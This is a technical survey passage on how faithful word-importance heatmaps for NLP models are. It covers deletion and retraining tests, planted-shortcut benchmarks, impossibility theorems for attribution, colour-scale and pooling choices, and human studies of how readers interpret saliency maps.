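Deletion tests also favour methods that work by deletion. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan point this out for Value Zeroing, which sets a token's representation to zero and measures the effect on the output. Value Zeroing should in theory do best on a test that measures changes in probability after zeroing tokens, because the method and the test calculate almost the same thing.

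The most serious objection to this test is that cut-up texts are unlike anything in the training data. When input reduction cut the Tesla question down to "did", the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91, a sufficiency of −0.13. A heatmap that highlighted only "did" would therefore pass the test, although it would not show how the model handled the full question.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* accounts for the objection in its definition of faithfulness. Scores are faithful for a stated set of changes to the text, such as masking a token, only if they predict the effects of those changes within a stated margin of error and the model saw such changed texts in training. Removal methods usually fail because the model was not trained on texts with words removed. Gradients fail to predict the effects within the margin because they describe changes far smaller than those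 a person would make to a text.

### Retraining, masking and random deletion

One reply is to train a new model on the cut-up texts, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapts this idea from image recognition, where it is called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The method replaces the highest-scoring words in every text, say the top 10%, with a mask token and trains a new model on the masked texts. The new model's accuracy shows how much useful information the masks have hidden. If accuracy falls further than it does after masking random words, the scores are faithful to some degree. The paper masks words instead of deleting them because the length of a text can also be a clue.

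If accuracy does not fall further, the result is unclear. The scores may be wrong, or the new model may have learned to use "wonderful" after "superb" was masked. The paper therefore proposes a recursive version. After each round, it computes new scores with the new model and masks the highest-scoring words, which should now include "wonderful". Each round requires training a model, so the method masks a share of the words at a time rather than one.

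Retraining resolves the objection about unfamiliar texts, but the accuracy it measures is that of a model that did not make the original prediction. Like Denil and colleagues' test with Naive Bayes, retraining tests whether the highlighted words contain information about the label, but the original model may have used other words.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids repeated retraining by fine-tuning a model once on texts with some words masked. The same model can then be used for both the predictions and the test. At each step, the procedure also checks that the masked text resembles the training texts. The paper argues that scores based on removing words are valid only for models trained this way. Most models are not, so it remains an open question whether the highlighted words drove their predictions.

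Another reply is to delete tokens less abruptly. Two tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, remove tokens at random, with probabilities based on their scores. In Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding, which is otherwise replaced by zeros. The test then measures how much closer the resulting output is to the original output than the output for an all-zero text is. Soft-NC reverses the probabilities, so high-scoring tokens are more likely to be removed.

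In January 2026, Huang and Chan showed that this can reward a map for keeping more text. If a method gives high scores to everything, most of the review survives and the output naturally stays close to the original. They tested film reviews on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Average number of tokens kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
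| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activity with its activity for a baseline input. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Random scores beat every established method in the table, which should disqualify the test.

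Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same share of the text. It raises all scores to a power chosen so that their average matches a target. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.5 to about 0.36. The ranking of the words by score stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and summarise the results in one number.

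With this correction, random scores came last on average in the keeping test, for both Llama and a second model, Mistral 7B. In the removal test, they still beat three of the seven established methods on Llama, and on Mistral they beat two and tied with a third. We can't tell from these results alone whether those methods are poor at finding what the model uses or the test is a poor measure of whether they find it.

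### Planting the answer

None of these tests has a correct answer to compare the maps with. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, by Bastings and four colleagues, shows why one is needed. It applies four methods to a film-review sentence read by BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once. The token "eastwood" has the highest score on a map of gradient sizes, the lowest on the maps from gradient times input and LIME, and a score in the middle on the map from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could find a map that supported the suspicion and another that contradicted it.

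They created correct answers by planting shortcuts, which are simple patterns that a model can use to predict the label. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the data and made them decide the label in three different ways:

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if a third special token is also present |
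| Ordered pair | "#0" and "#1" are both present, and whichever comes first decides the label |

Real data contains similar patterns. Some classifiers treat words for social groups as a sign that a comment is toxic. Film review classifiers have learned to ignore most of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" is a sign of a negative review only when it appears with the other words in that order, which is why the second and third rules involve two tokens.

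Bastings and colleagues copied texts from a real dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels according to the rule. The additional texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the rules with two tokens, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that this token alone would not determine the label.

Accuracy tests showed that the models used the shortcuts. On test texts with planted tokens, the models trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models with the same design trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance level, so nothing else in the texts could have revealed the label. Mixed training lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so these were still normal classifiers. It is also known which inputs matter to Hao's hand-built LSTMs,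 but their weights are artificial.

A good map should give the planted tokens the highest scores. Precision measures how often this happens. For a single token, it is the share of texts in which that token ranks first. For two tokens, it is the average share of the pair found in the top two places. These are the averages over three datasets, two of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments:

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
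|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 77% | 51% | 53% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Gradient times input | 100% | 60% | 87% | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100% | 78% | 86% | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 100% | 76% | 76% | 80% | 57% | 60% |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 100% | 78% | 77% | 99% | 75% | 75% |

The size of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values, finds almost every planted token in BERT but only about half of each pair in the LSTM. Gradient times input works much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has connections that skip parts of each layer, but they did not test this.

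A method that did perfectly on the simplest shortcut could still do poorly on others. For the LSTM on long film reviews, gradient times input found every planted token when the shortcut was a single token, but its precision was only 35% when the shortcut was a token in context.

Details that captions usually omit also made a large difference. Averaging the signed values of BERT's gradient, instead of measuring its size, lowered precision to between 34% and 46%, presumably because positive and negative values cancel. For integrated gradients on BERT with a mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the class score lowered precision for a single token in short reviews from 71% to 48%. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. With a zero baseline, BERT's precision was the same as for gradient times input, so the extra computation did not improve precision.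 LIME generally did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask, possibly because BERT had not seen masks while learning the task.

Precision can also miss failures. On the Wikipedia comments, two gradient methods had similar precision for the LSTM's ordered pairs, 56% and 60%. A reader had to go down to the 13th word on average to find both tokens with the first method, and to the 21st with the second, despite its higher precision.

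For BERT, these results are strong evidence that the size of the gradient can reveal a simple shortcut. But they come from only one trained model in each setting, and the planted tokens are unusual because they have no meaning outside the rule and always indicate the correct label. A natural review contains many weak, overlapping clues, and "dull" may count for less after "never". A method that finds one decisive token might still misjudge how much each of ten ordinary words contributed. The test also doesn't measure whether the lower ranks are right or whether a word counted for or against the label.

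Even a perfect heatmap of the ordered pair would highlight both tokens in every text, whether the label was 0 or 1, and the reader would have to guess that their order mattered. Bastings and colleagues tested only shortcuts made of particular words because a heatmap could hardly reveal a more abstract one, such as the overlap between two sentences.

### A proof about adding up to the total

The tests measure how often a method works on particular models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit on what a whole class of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can show about what a model would do if an input changed.

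The proof covers methods that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, then each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

With one input, completeness alone fixes the score, as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
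|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 − 7x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 5 | 1 | −4 | −1 |

The first two functions have the same score, but a slight increase in the input raises one output and lowers the other. The last two are identical from 0.5 upwards, so they respond the same way to any small change at 1, yet their scores have opposite signs. The score depends on the function's behavior at the baseline, which may be far from the text in question.

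A score of zero can also mislead. The function 4x(1 − x) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so its score is 0, but its slope at x = 1 is −4. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on survival, but this inference is not valid in general.

The proof for many inputs works the same way. It starts with any behaviour near the input, then changes the function farther from the input until the score reaches any chosen value. Linearity ensures that the other inputs do not interfere. So two models can behave in any two different ways near the input, such as one rising and the other falling, and still have the same score.

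The theorem applies to a user who must choose between the two behaviours from the scores alone. Let A be the share of correct answers when the first behaviour is true and B the share when the second is true, each measured on the model for which that share is lowest. Then A + B cannot be more than 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always choosing the first behaviour gives 1 + 0 = 1, so using the scores cannot guarantee a higher total than ignoring them.

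The theorem assumes that the input can vary within some range around its current value, and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside that range. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes the bent functions. Reasonably large networks with ReLU units meet this second assumption. Complete and linear methods do give the right answer for linear models, which don't meet it.

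The theorem concerns the least favourable functions, which training might rarely produce, so it doesn't show that the scores are useless for every trained network. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a random value of a, a complete score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time under the conditions they set. They also ran experiments on real networks, using five datasets of tables, such as credit applications and chess positions, and three of images.

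For each dataset they trained ten networks and set two tasks. The first was to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and the second was to predict whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but no method did on images.

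None of the data was text. A language model's embeddings can vary continuously, so the theorem applies to small changes in them, but most readers of a heatmap want to know what would happen with a different word. Bilodeau and colleagues write that the proof extends to inputs with discrete values if there are more than a few possible values, as there are in a vocabulary. Experiments are needed to find out how often the scores mislead readers about ordinary edits to a text.

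They propose testing the model directly. To learn whether it would still call a review positive without "not", one deletes the word and runs the model again. The objection to cut-up texts is weaker here because the question is about the cut-up text itself. Broader questions take more runs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether changes of up to 5% in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The test would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. This calculation assumes a known limit on how sharply the model's output can change as its inputs change.

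Others have proved related limits. Bilodeau and colleagues report that Fokkema and colleagues showed that methods whose scores change smoothly with the input can fail to show a person with a borderline case how to get a different decision. Han and colleagues showed that methods based on altering the input always have some region where their scores do not match the model.

### Correlated inputs

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim a broader result in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint about inputs that carry overlapping information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income in a credit model. A model may rely on one of these inputs, then on the other when it is retrained from a different random start. They prove that no ranking of such inputs can reflect each model, stay the same across models and avoid ties. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were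 unstable in this way.

"Superb" and "wonderful" could compete like this too, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's LSTMs produced different attention maps from different random starts. But Caraker and colleagues study how inputs rank for a model as a whole, mostly on tabular data, while a word heatmap explains one prediction by one model. The heatmap can be faithful to that model even if another model would produce a different one. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of 25 or more models, which gives stable results but no longer explains any individual model.

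A computer check of their proofs confirms that the conclusions follow from the stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions suit a language model. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about what a user can learn from a method that has both completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients does. The preprint also misdescribes the theorem as a proof that no method can have both.

### Putting the evidence together

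Integrated gradients found every single planted token in some LSTMs, yet the theorem shows that its scores can be no more informative than random guessing. These results are compatible because they concern different tasks. To find a planted token, a method only has to rank it above the other words in a network trained to depend on it. The theorem is about predicting what would happen if the input changed, for any network that the user cannot rule out. A developer can reasonably use a heatmap to look for suspicious words, and should then edit the text to test how those words affect the prediction.

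Deletion tests provide weaker evidence than tests with planted tokens, because a poor result may come from the map, the damaged text or a second word with the same meaning. But they are the easiest to run on a new model, and they remain common. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to compare methods on six language models, with only seven prompts. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also measures the response to altered input, and reports that its graphs beat direct maps in all 40 of its comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average.

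How much depends on the choice of test is clear from Huang and Chan's comparison. These methods had the best average results:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the highest-scoring tokens first | Value Zeroing | Attention weights |
| Add the highest-scoring tokens first | DeepLIFT | Plain gradient |
| Keep tokens at random, equal amounts | DeepLIFT | Gradient times input and plain gradient |
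| Remove tokens at random, equal amounts | Grad-ELLM | Grad-ELLM |

On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, attention weights did best in the random keeping test, even though researchers had found many problems with them. Grad-ELLM has the most consistent record in the table, but Huang and Chan chose the best-scoring number of layers for it on each dataset and model, and ran most of the other methods with default settings. They also planted no shortcuts in these models, so the top-scoring methods can't be checked against a known answer.

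## How the colours are drawn and how people read them, from 2019

A heatmap can mislead even when its scores are faithful. Its designer has to decide which output the map explains, how to get one number per word and how dark to make each colour. Details such as the length of a word also affect how important it looks to readers.

### Choosing the output

A model with three labels computes three class scores, so one text can have three different maps. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, note that most studies explain the label with the highest score. They tested an alternative, which is to explain the loss for the correct label. The choice matters most when the model is wrong, because a map for the predicted label then shows the evidence for the mistake rather than the evidence for the correct label.

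A word can also support several labels at once. Suppose "match" adds 2.0 to a news classifier's score for "tennis" and 1.9 to its score for "football", while "racket" adds 1.0 to "tennis" and nothing to "football". On a map for "tennis", "match" is darker than "racket", although it hardly helps the classifier choose between the two sports. A contrastive map subtracts one set of scores from the other:

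contrastive score = score for one output − score for the other

"Match" now scores 0.1 and "racket" 1.0. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses such scores for language models, with a token and an alternative to it as the two outputs. A different alternative can produce a different map, so the caption has to name the one used.

### One number per word

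The rule for pooling a word's gradient values into one score can matter more than the choice of output. Zaman and Belinkov measured the rule's effect on multilingual models that judge whether one sentence implies another, as in SNLI. If a model treats a sentence and its translation alike, matching words should get similar scores. A program paired the English words with their translations. Where the two German words "20 Uhr" correspond to "8pm", they added the German words' scores. They then compared the ranking of the English words with the rankings from Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

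In a separate test on English sentences, they compared maps with words that people had marked as important, again with 1 as the best possible value:

| Method and pooling rule | Agreement between languages | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, average | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Gradient times input, length | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.61 | 0.63 |
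| Layer activation, average | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Layer activation, length | 0.70 | 0.44 |

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The average ranks words in the same order as the usual dot product, so the standard form of gradient times input showed almost no agreement between languages.

But agreement between languages is only weak evidence of faithfulness. Layer activation measures how active the units at a word's position are and ignores the prediction, yet it reached 0.70. The deletion tests hardly separated the pooling rules. Removing the top words lowered the probability by 0.29 with the average and by 0.31 with the length, which also discards the sign.

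Small differences in the formula can change the colours without changing the words' ranking. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) gives the formula for the length without the square root. This turns scores of 1 and 3 into 1 and 9, so the weaker word almost disappears from the map.

A heatmap also needs a rule for combining the scores of word pieces. Suppose "van", "dam" and "me" score +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, and "dull", a single token, scores −0.3. Adding the pieces gives "Van Damme" +0.4, a stronger colour than "dull", while averaging them gives +0.13, a weaker one. Adding preserves the total for methods whose scores add up to the prediction, but it can give names and rare words stronger colours simply because they consist of more pieces.

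### Sign and scale

Some displays don't show which label a word counted towards. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), an experiment with genuine and fake hotel reviews, highlights the ten most important words in each review. One version ranks them by LIME scores, which can be positive or negative. Another uses BERT's attention weights, which have no sign, so a reader cannot tell whether a word counted towards "fake" or "genuine". Both versions leave the eleventh word uncoloured, even if its score was almost the same as the tenth's.

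Heatmaps that show both positive and negative scores don't all use the same colours for them. Red marks a positive score in the heatmap from Sun and colleagues' survey, but a negative score in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, which uses blue and purple for positive scores.

The scale determines how dark a given score looks. Many displays give the darkest shade to the highest score in each text. Take two short reviews in which only two words have scores:

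| Review | Word | Score | Shade on the review's own scale | Shade on a shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "usual" | 0.02 | 100% | 1% |
| A | "plot" | 0.01 | 50% | 0.5% |
| B | "superb" | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| B | "acting" | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |

When each review is coloured on its own scale, the two look equally colourful. But if the scores add up to the class score, review A has a class score of 0.03 and a probability of 50.7%, so the model is practically undecided. Review B has a class score of 3.0 and a probability of 95%.

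A shared scale avoids this problem. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) divided all their SHAP scores by 0.405, the largest in their data. A score of 0.02 then gets 5% of the full colour wherever it occurs. But a single extreme score makes every other text paler. A numbered colour bar would help with either scale.

### Several maps on one screen

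Software can make it easier to notice when a map depends on such choices. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presents a free program from Google that runs in a web browser. The program shows gradient and LIME maps of the same text together, along with attention weights and the model's predictions. Users can compare two models on one text or one model on two texts, and can edit a text and run the model again. When it came out, the program could handle about 10,000 texts at once.

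The contradictory maps of "eastwood" in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* come from this program. A developer who sees them together has reason not to trust the first map, but still can't tell which one is right.

Tenney and colleagues use the editor to check a map. They wanted to know how well a BERT model handles negation, and found that it classified all 56 test sentences containing "not" correctly. For one of these sentences, the maps gave high scores to "not" and "ultimate". They then edited it:

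| Sentence | Prediction |
|---|---|
| It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | Negative |
| It's the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | Strongly positive |
| It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie. | Mildly positive |

The edits confirm that both words matter, and they also show that the effect of "not" depends on the word it negates.

### Why researchers coloured words at random

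Designers of heatmaps generally assume that readers take the colours at face value. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this assumption with 50 crowdworkers. Each saw 150 short sentences from English reviews, with words in different shades of red, and rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one word in each sentence was to a model that judges sentiment. This produced 7,500 ratings.

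Schuff and colleagues assigned the colours at random instead of taking them from a model, and every participant saw new ones. With a model's scores, sentiment words would probably have been darker than other words, and it would have been hard to tell whether people rated "horrible" highly because of its colour or its meaning. Random colours put every kind of word in every shade. They also produce some maps that make no sense to a person, which is useful because a model's reasoning may make no sense to a person either. Since there was no model to misrepresent, the maps couldn't be unfaithful, so any distortion had to come from how people read them.

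There is no correct rating for a given shade of red. Schuff and colleagues therefore looked for differences between words with the same colour. Their statistical model treats perceived importance as a sum of curves, with adjustments for individual participants and sentences:

perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + …

If people went only by the colour of the word, every other curve would be flat.

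They repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, longer sentences and a fact-checking task, and again in English with real scores from integrated gradients. Jacovi and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on English sentences from Wikipedia. These factors had a statistically significant effect on the ratings, where a dash means that there is no result:

| Factor | English reviews, random colours | German, random colours | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random colours |
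|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no |
| Order of presentation | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Colour rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sentiment of the word | yes | – | no | – |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes |
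| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes |

Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people read the maps roughly as intended. But word length distorted the ratings in all four experiments. In the first, perceived importance rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area behind a longer word. They couldn't fully explain the fall, and in German the ratings levelled off at about 15 letters instead of falling.

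Words in longer sentences received lower ratings. Longer sentences contain more shades, and Schuff and colleagues think people hesitate to give the top rating when they don't know what the darkest possible red looks like. Ratings also rose over the 150 sentences, perhaps because people began cautiously. The effect of colour rank suggests that participants compared words with their neighbours instead of judging each shade by itself. One participant wrote that they gave a word a 3 because it had the third-darkest of four shades.

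### Readers' own opinions

People rated words with strong positive or negative sentiment higher than neutral words of the same colour. They apparently confused what mattered to the model with what would matter to them. One participant saw a full stop in red but couldn't think why it would be important, and rated it 3.

This is a serious problem for finding errors in a model. When Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", the map was useful because it highlighted a word no person would have chosen. A reader who discounts such words will miss these errors, even if the map is right.

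Some participants also treated very pale words as if they had no colour. One guessed that the model hadn't noticed a surname. A shared colour scale makes this misreading more likely, because it turns many small scores into pale shades.

### Bars and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their experiment with integrated gradients. Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with bar charts and 50 with corrected colours, and together they gave 9,000 ratings.

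The bar charts show each score as a bar in a separate area above or below the text, with a fixed height for the maximum score. A long word gets no more ink than a short one, and the effect of word length almost disappeared. Overall, people gave lower ratings with bars than with colours.

To correct the colours, a program uses the statistical model from the first experiment to predict which words people will overrate or underrate. It makes the overrated words paler and the underrated ones darker, and repeats this until the predicted error is small. This flattened the curve for the order of presentation, but there was little to correct because order had no significant effect on ratings of the ordinary colours in that experiment either. The method also replaced the distortion from word length with a different one that was just as bad.

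Most of the other distortions remained with both remedies. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to stop people from judging words relative to one another, because a bar has a visible minimum and maximum, but colour rank still affected people's judgements. Another drawback of corrected colours is that two words with the same score can have different shades. That may help a reader's first impression, but anyone who wants the actual scores needs the numbers too.

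### "New" next to "York"

Jacovi and colleagues tested whether the colour of one word changes how people see the next. A model may give separate scores to "New" and "York", but people read them as one name. In the main experiment, 64 people rated words in 150 Wikipedia sentences, with random colours presented as the output of a fact-checking model. Another 36 people rated words coloured by real SHAP scores.

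With random colours, a dark "New" made a moderately coloured "York" look more important, an effect Jacovi and colleagues call assimilation. They also found that a dark word made an unrelated neighbour look less important, which is called contrast.

The effects were small compared with those of other factors. F is a test statistic that is larger when a factor clearly improves the prediction of the ratings, and p is the probability of a result at least as large if the factor had no effect:

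| Factor | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the word itself | 580.89 | below 0.0001 |
| Order of presentation | 22.02 | below 0.0001 |
| Word length | 16.44 | below 0.0001 |
| Left neighbour, unrelated | 1.50 | 0.002 |
| Left neighbour, same phrase | 0.51 | 0.038 |
| Right neighbour, unrelated | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Right neighbour, same phrase | 0.00 | 0.578 |

Testing four kinds of neighbour raises the risk of a false positive. A strict threshold would be 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, and only the unrelated left neighbour meets it. The SHAP experiment also found assimilation and contrast, but from right neighbours in the same phrase. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. They describe their result as proof that the effect exists in one realistic setting. Neighbours probably matter, but the evidence doesn't settle which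 neighbour matters or in which direction.

### Predicting what the model will do

People can misjudge a shade and still learn something useful from a heatmap, so a more practical test is whether they understand the model better with the map than without it. If they don't, they may have misread an accurate map, or the map may not reflect how the model made its prediction.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked students with some training in computer science or statistics to predict a model's output in two ways:

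- In forward simulation, participants study 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predict its output for new texts. They study the same examples again with explanations added, and repeat the predictions.
- In counterfactual simulation, participants see a text and the model's prediction, and predict its output for an edited version. They then do this again with an explanation of the original prediction.

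The model was right on half of the test texts and wrong on the other half, so participants gained nothing by simply guessing the correct label. They saw LIME, one of the five kinds of explanation, as a list of five words with their weights rather than as coloured text.

Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the film-review model's output about 63% of the time. LIME raised this by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of almost 10 points, so the true effect could be a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. For a model that predicts people's income from a table of personal data, LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11 points. The gain may have been larger because every person in the table has the same few attributes, so what a reader learns from one case applies to the next, while each review uses different words.

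In one example, LIME's weights would have misled even a careful reader. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events" as negative. LIME gave five words of the first sentence weights below 0.04, compared with a constant of 0.91 in its linear model. A reader would conclude that changing these words hardly matters, but three of them were among the words that differed in the second sentence. A heatmap with colours scaled to the first sentence alone would have been misleading in another way, by giving full colour to a word with a weight below 0.04.

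Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's prediction. LIME had the highest average rating for text, at 4.78. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model's output better when they had rated an explanation highly, so ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether explanations help people predict what the model will do.

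Because such tests need many people, researchers now sometimes use language models in their place. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts salience scores into words and tests whether they help to predict a model's output for edited texts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that, in comparisons of this kind by Hong and Roth, a model's own written reasoning was substantially more helpful than salience scores. It also warns that a language model can make its predictions without using the explanation. A language model that receives scores as text does not judge shades of red, so the results provide little evidence about coloured maps.

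### Editing hotel reviews

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that helps to separate the two explanations. They trained a word-count classifier and a BERT model to recognise fake hotel reviews. The models were right 88% and 90% of the time, and people about 60%, so participants had few useful ideas of their own about how to spot fakes.

The 173 crowdworkers first guessed a model's prediction for a review, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence without changing what it said about the stay. Changing "My husband and I" to "We" was allowed. In 20 training reviews, most groups saw highlights that changed as they typed, while the control groups saw only the model's predictions and confidence. In 10 test reviews, nobody saw highlights:

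| Model and highlights | Correct guesses | Drop in confidence, training | Drop in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, none | 53.1% | 8.0 points | 5.9 points |
| Word counts, the model's own weights | 54.5% | 21.3 points | 8.9 points |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 points | 9.2 points |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 points | 6.1 points |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 points | 10.4 points |
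| BERT, weights of a simpler model | 60.5% | 22.6 points | 14.9 points |
| BERT, the same weights and a word list | 55.7% | 29.9 points | 23.6 points |

None of the highlights clearly improved people's guesses. Unfaithful scores can't explain this for the word-count classifier, because its weights are the actual calculation. People did use the map and at least partly understood it. While they could see it, they changed the predicted label in 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% in the control group. When they couldn't see it, they did so in 16.0%, compared with 15.0% in the control group.

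A correct map thus helped people with the review in front of them, but they learned little from it about the next one. In the test, confidence dropped 3 points more than in the control group. Arora and colleagues call this significant, but the interval in their results runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero. Adding up many weights is also hard. They cite an experiment on property prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two inputs but not one with eight.

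The LIME group had a different problem, which seems to have been the scores rather than how people read them. In these reviews, 67% of the group's first substitutions were on the top fifth of highlighted words, more than in any other group, so people were paying attention to the highlighting. But changing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than changing the words that integrated gradients highlighted.

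A summary of the whole model helped most. Arora and colleagues trained a word-count classifier to imitate BERT on 13,700 other reviews, and it agreed with BERT 88% of the time. They highlighted words according to the classifier's weights and listed the 20 strongest words for each label. In the test, people who had seen this list lowered BERT's confidence by 14 points more than the control group did. A developer who wants to know what a model has learned may therefore find such a list more useful than a series of heatmaps.

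### When to trust the prediction

Many people who see a heatmap want to decide whether to follow the model's advice, not to predict what the model will do. They can make two kinds of error. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) defines over-reliance as following a wrong suggestion and under-reliance as rejecting a correct one. A useful explanation should reduce both. An explanation that only makes people more trusting reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

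In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, the vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively. A few liked it as a quick aid when they didn't need much depth. Some saw the highlights as information about the review as well as about the system's reasoning. One said of an explanation that "it shows whether the review is good". Another wanted a short note beside the highlights to explain their relevance.

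These are opinions, and Hase and Bansal's ratings are a reason not to treat them as a measure of usefulness. Written explanations don't necessarily lead to better decisions either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI system's predictions more often when it added a written explanation. An exploratory analysis found that much of this increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and the accuracy of participants' decisions did not meaningfully change.

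## Heatmaps for generated text

When a language model writes a passage, each output token has its own heatmap, as in the grid for Li and colleagues' autoencoder. Each token depends on the prompt and on the output tokens before it.

With N prompt tokens and T output tokens, the grid has N × T scores for the influence of the prompt on the output, plus T(T − 1)/2 for the influence of earlier output tokens on later ones. A 100-token prompt and a 200-token answer give 20,000 scores for the prompt and another 19,900 within the answer.

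The generated text stays fixed while a method computes these scores. Removing a prompt token therefore shows how much less likely the model becomes to produce the next token it generated, but not what it would have written without that prompt token. Gradient methods need a backward pass for each output token. Removal needs one run for each removed token, and that run covers every output token because a transformer computes the probabilities of all the tokens in a fixed text at once.

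### Reducing the grid to one map

The simplest reduction is to keep the scores for one output token, which works well when the answer is a label. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan ask a language model to classify a film review, then compute scores for only the label word, such as "Negative".

Their method, Grad-ELLM, computes a new map at each output token. In each layer it uses, prompt token i gets the score

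max(0, λᵢ × (w₁vᵢ₁ + w₂vᵢ₂ + …))

Here vᵢ₁, vᵢ₂ and so on are the numbers in the token's value vector, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the gradients of the output token's class score with respect to the layer's attention output. The factor λᵢ measures how well the token matches the layer's query, on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and Chan use it instead of ordinary attention weights, which would concentrate on too few tokens. A token scores highly if its value vector pushes the class score up, and gets zero if it pushes the class score down.

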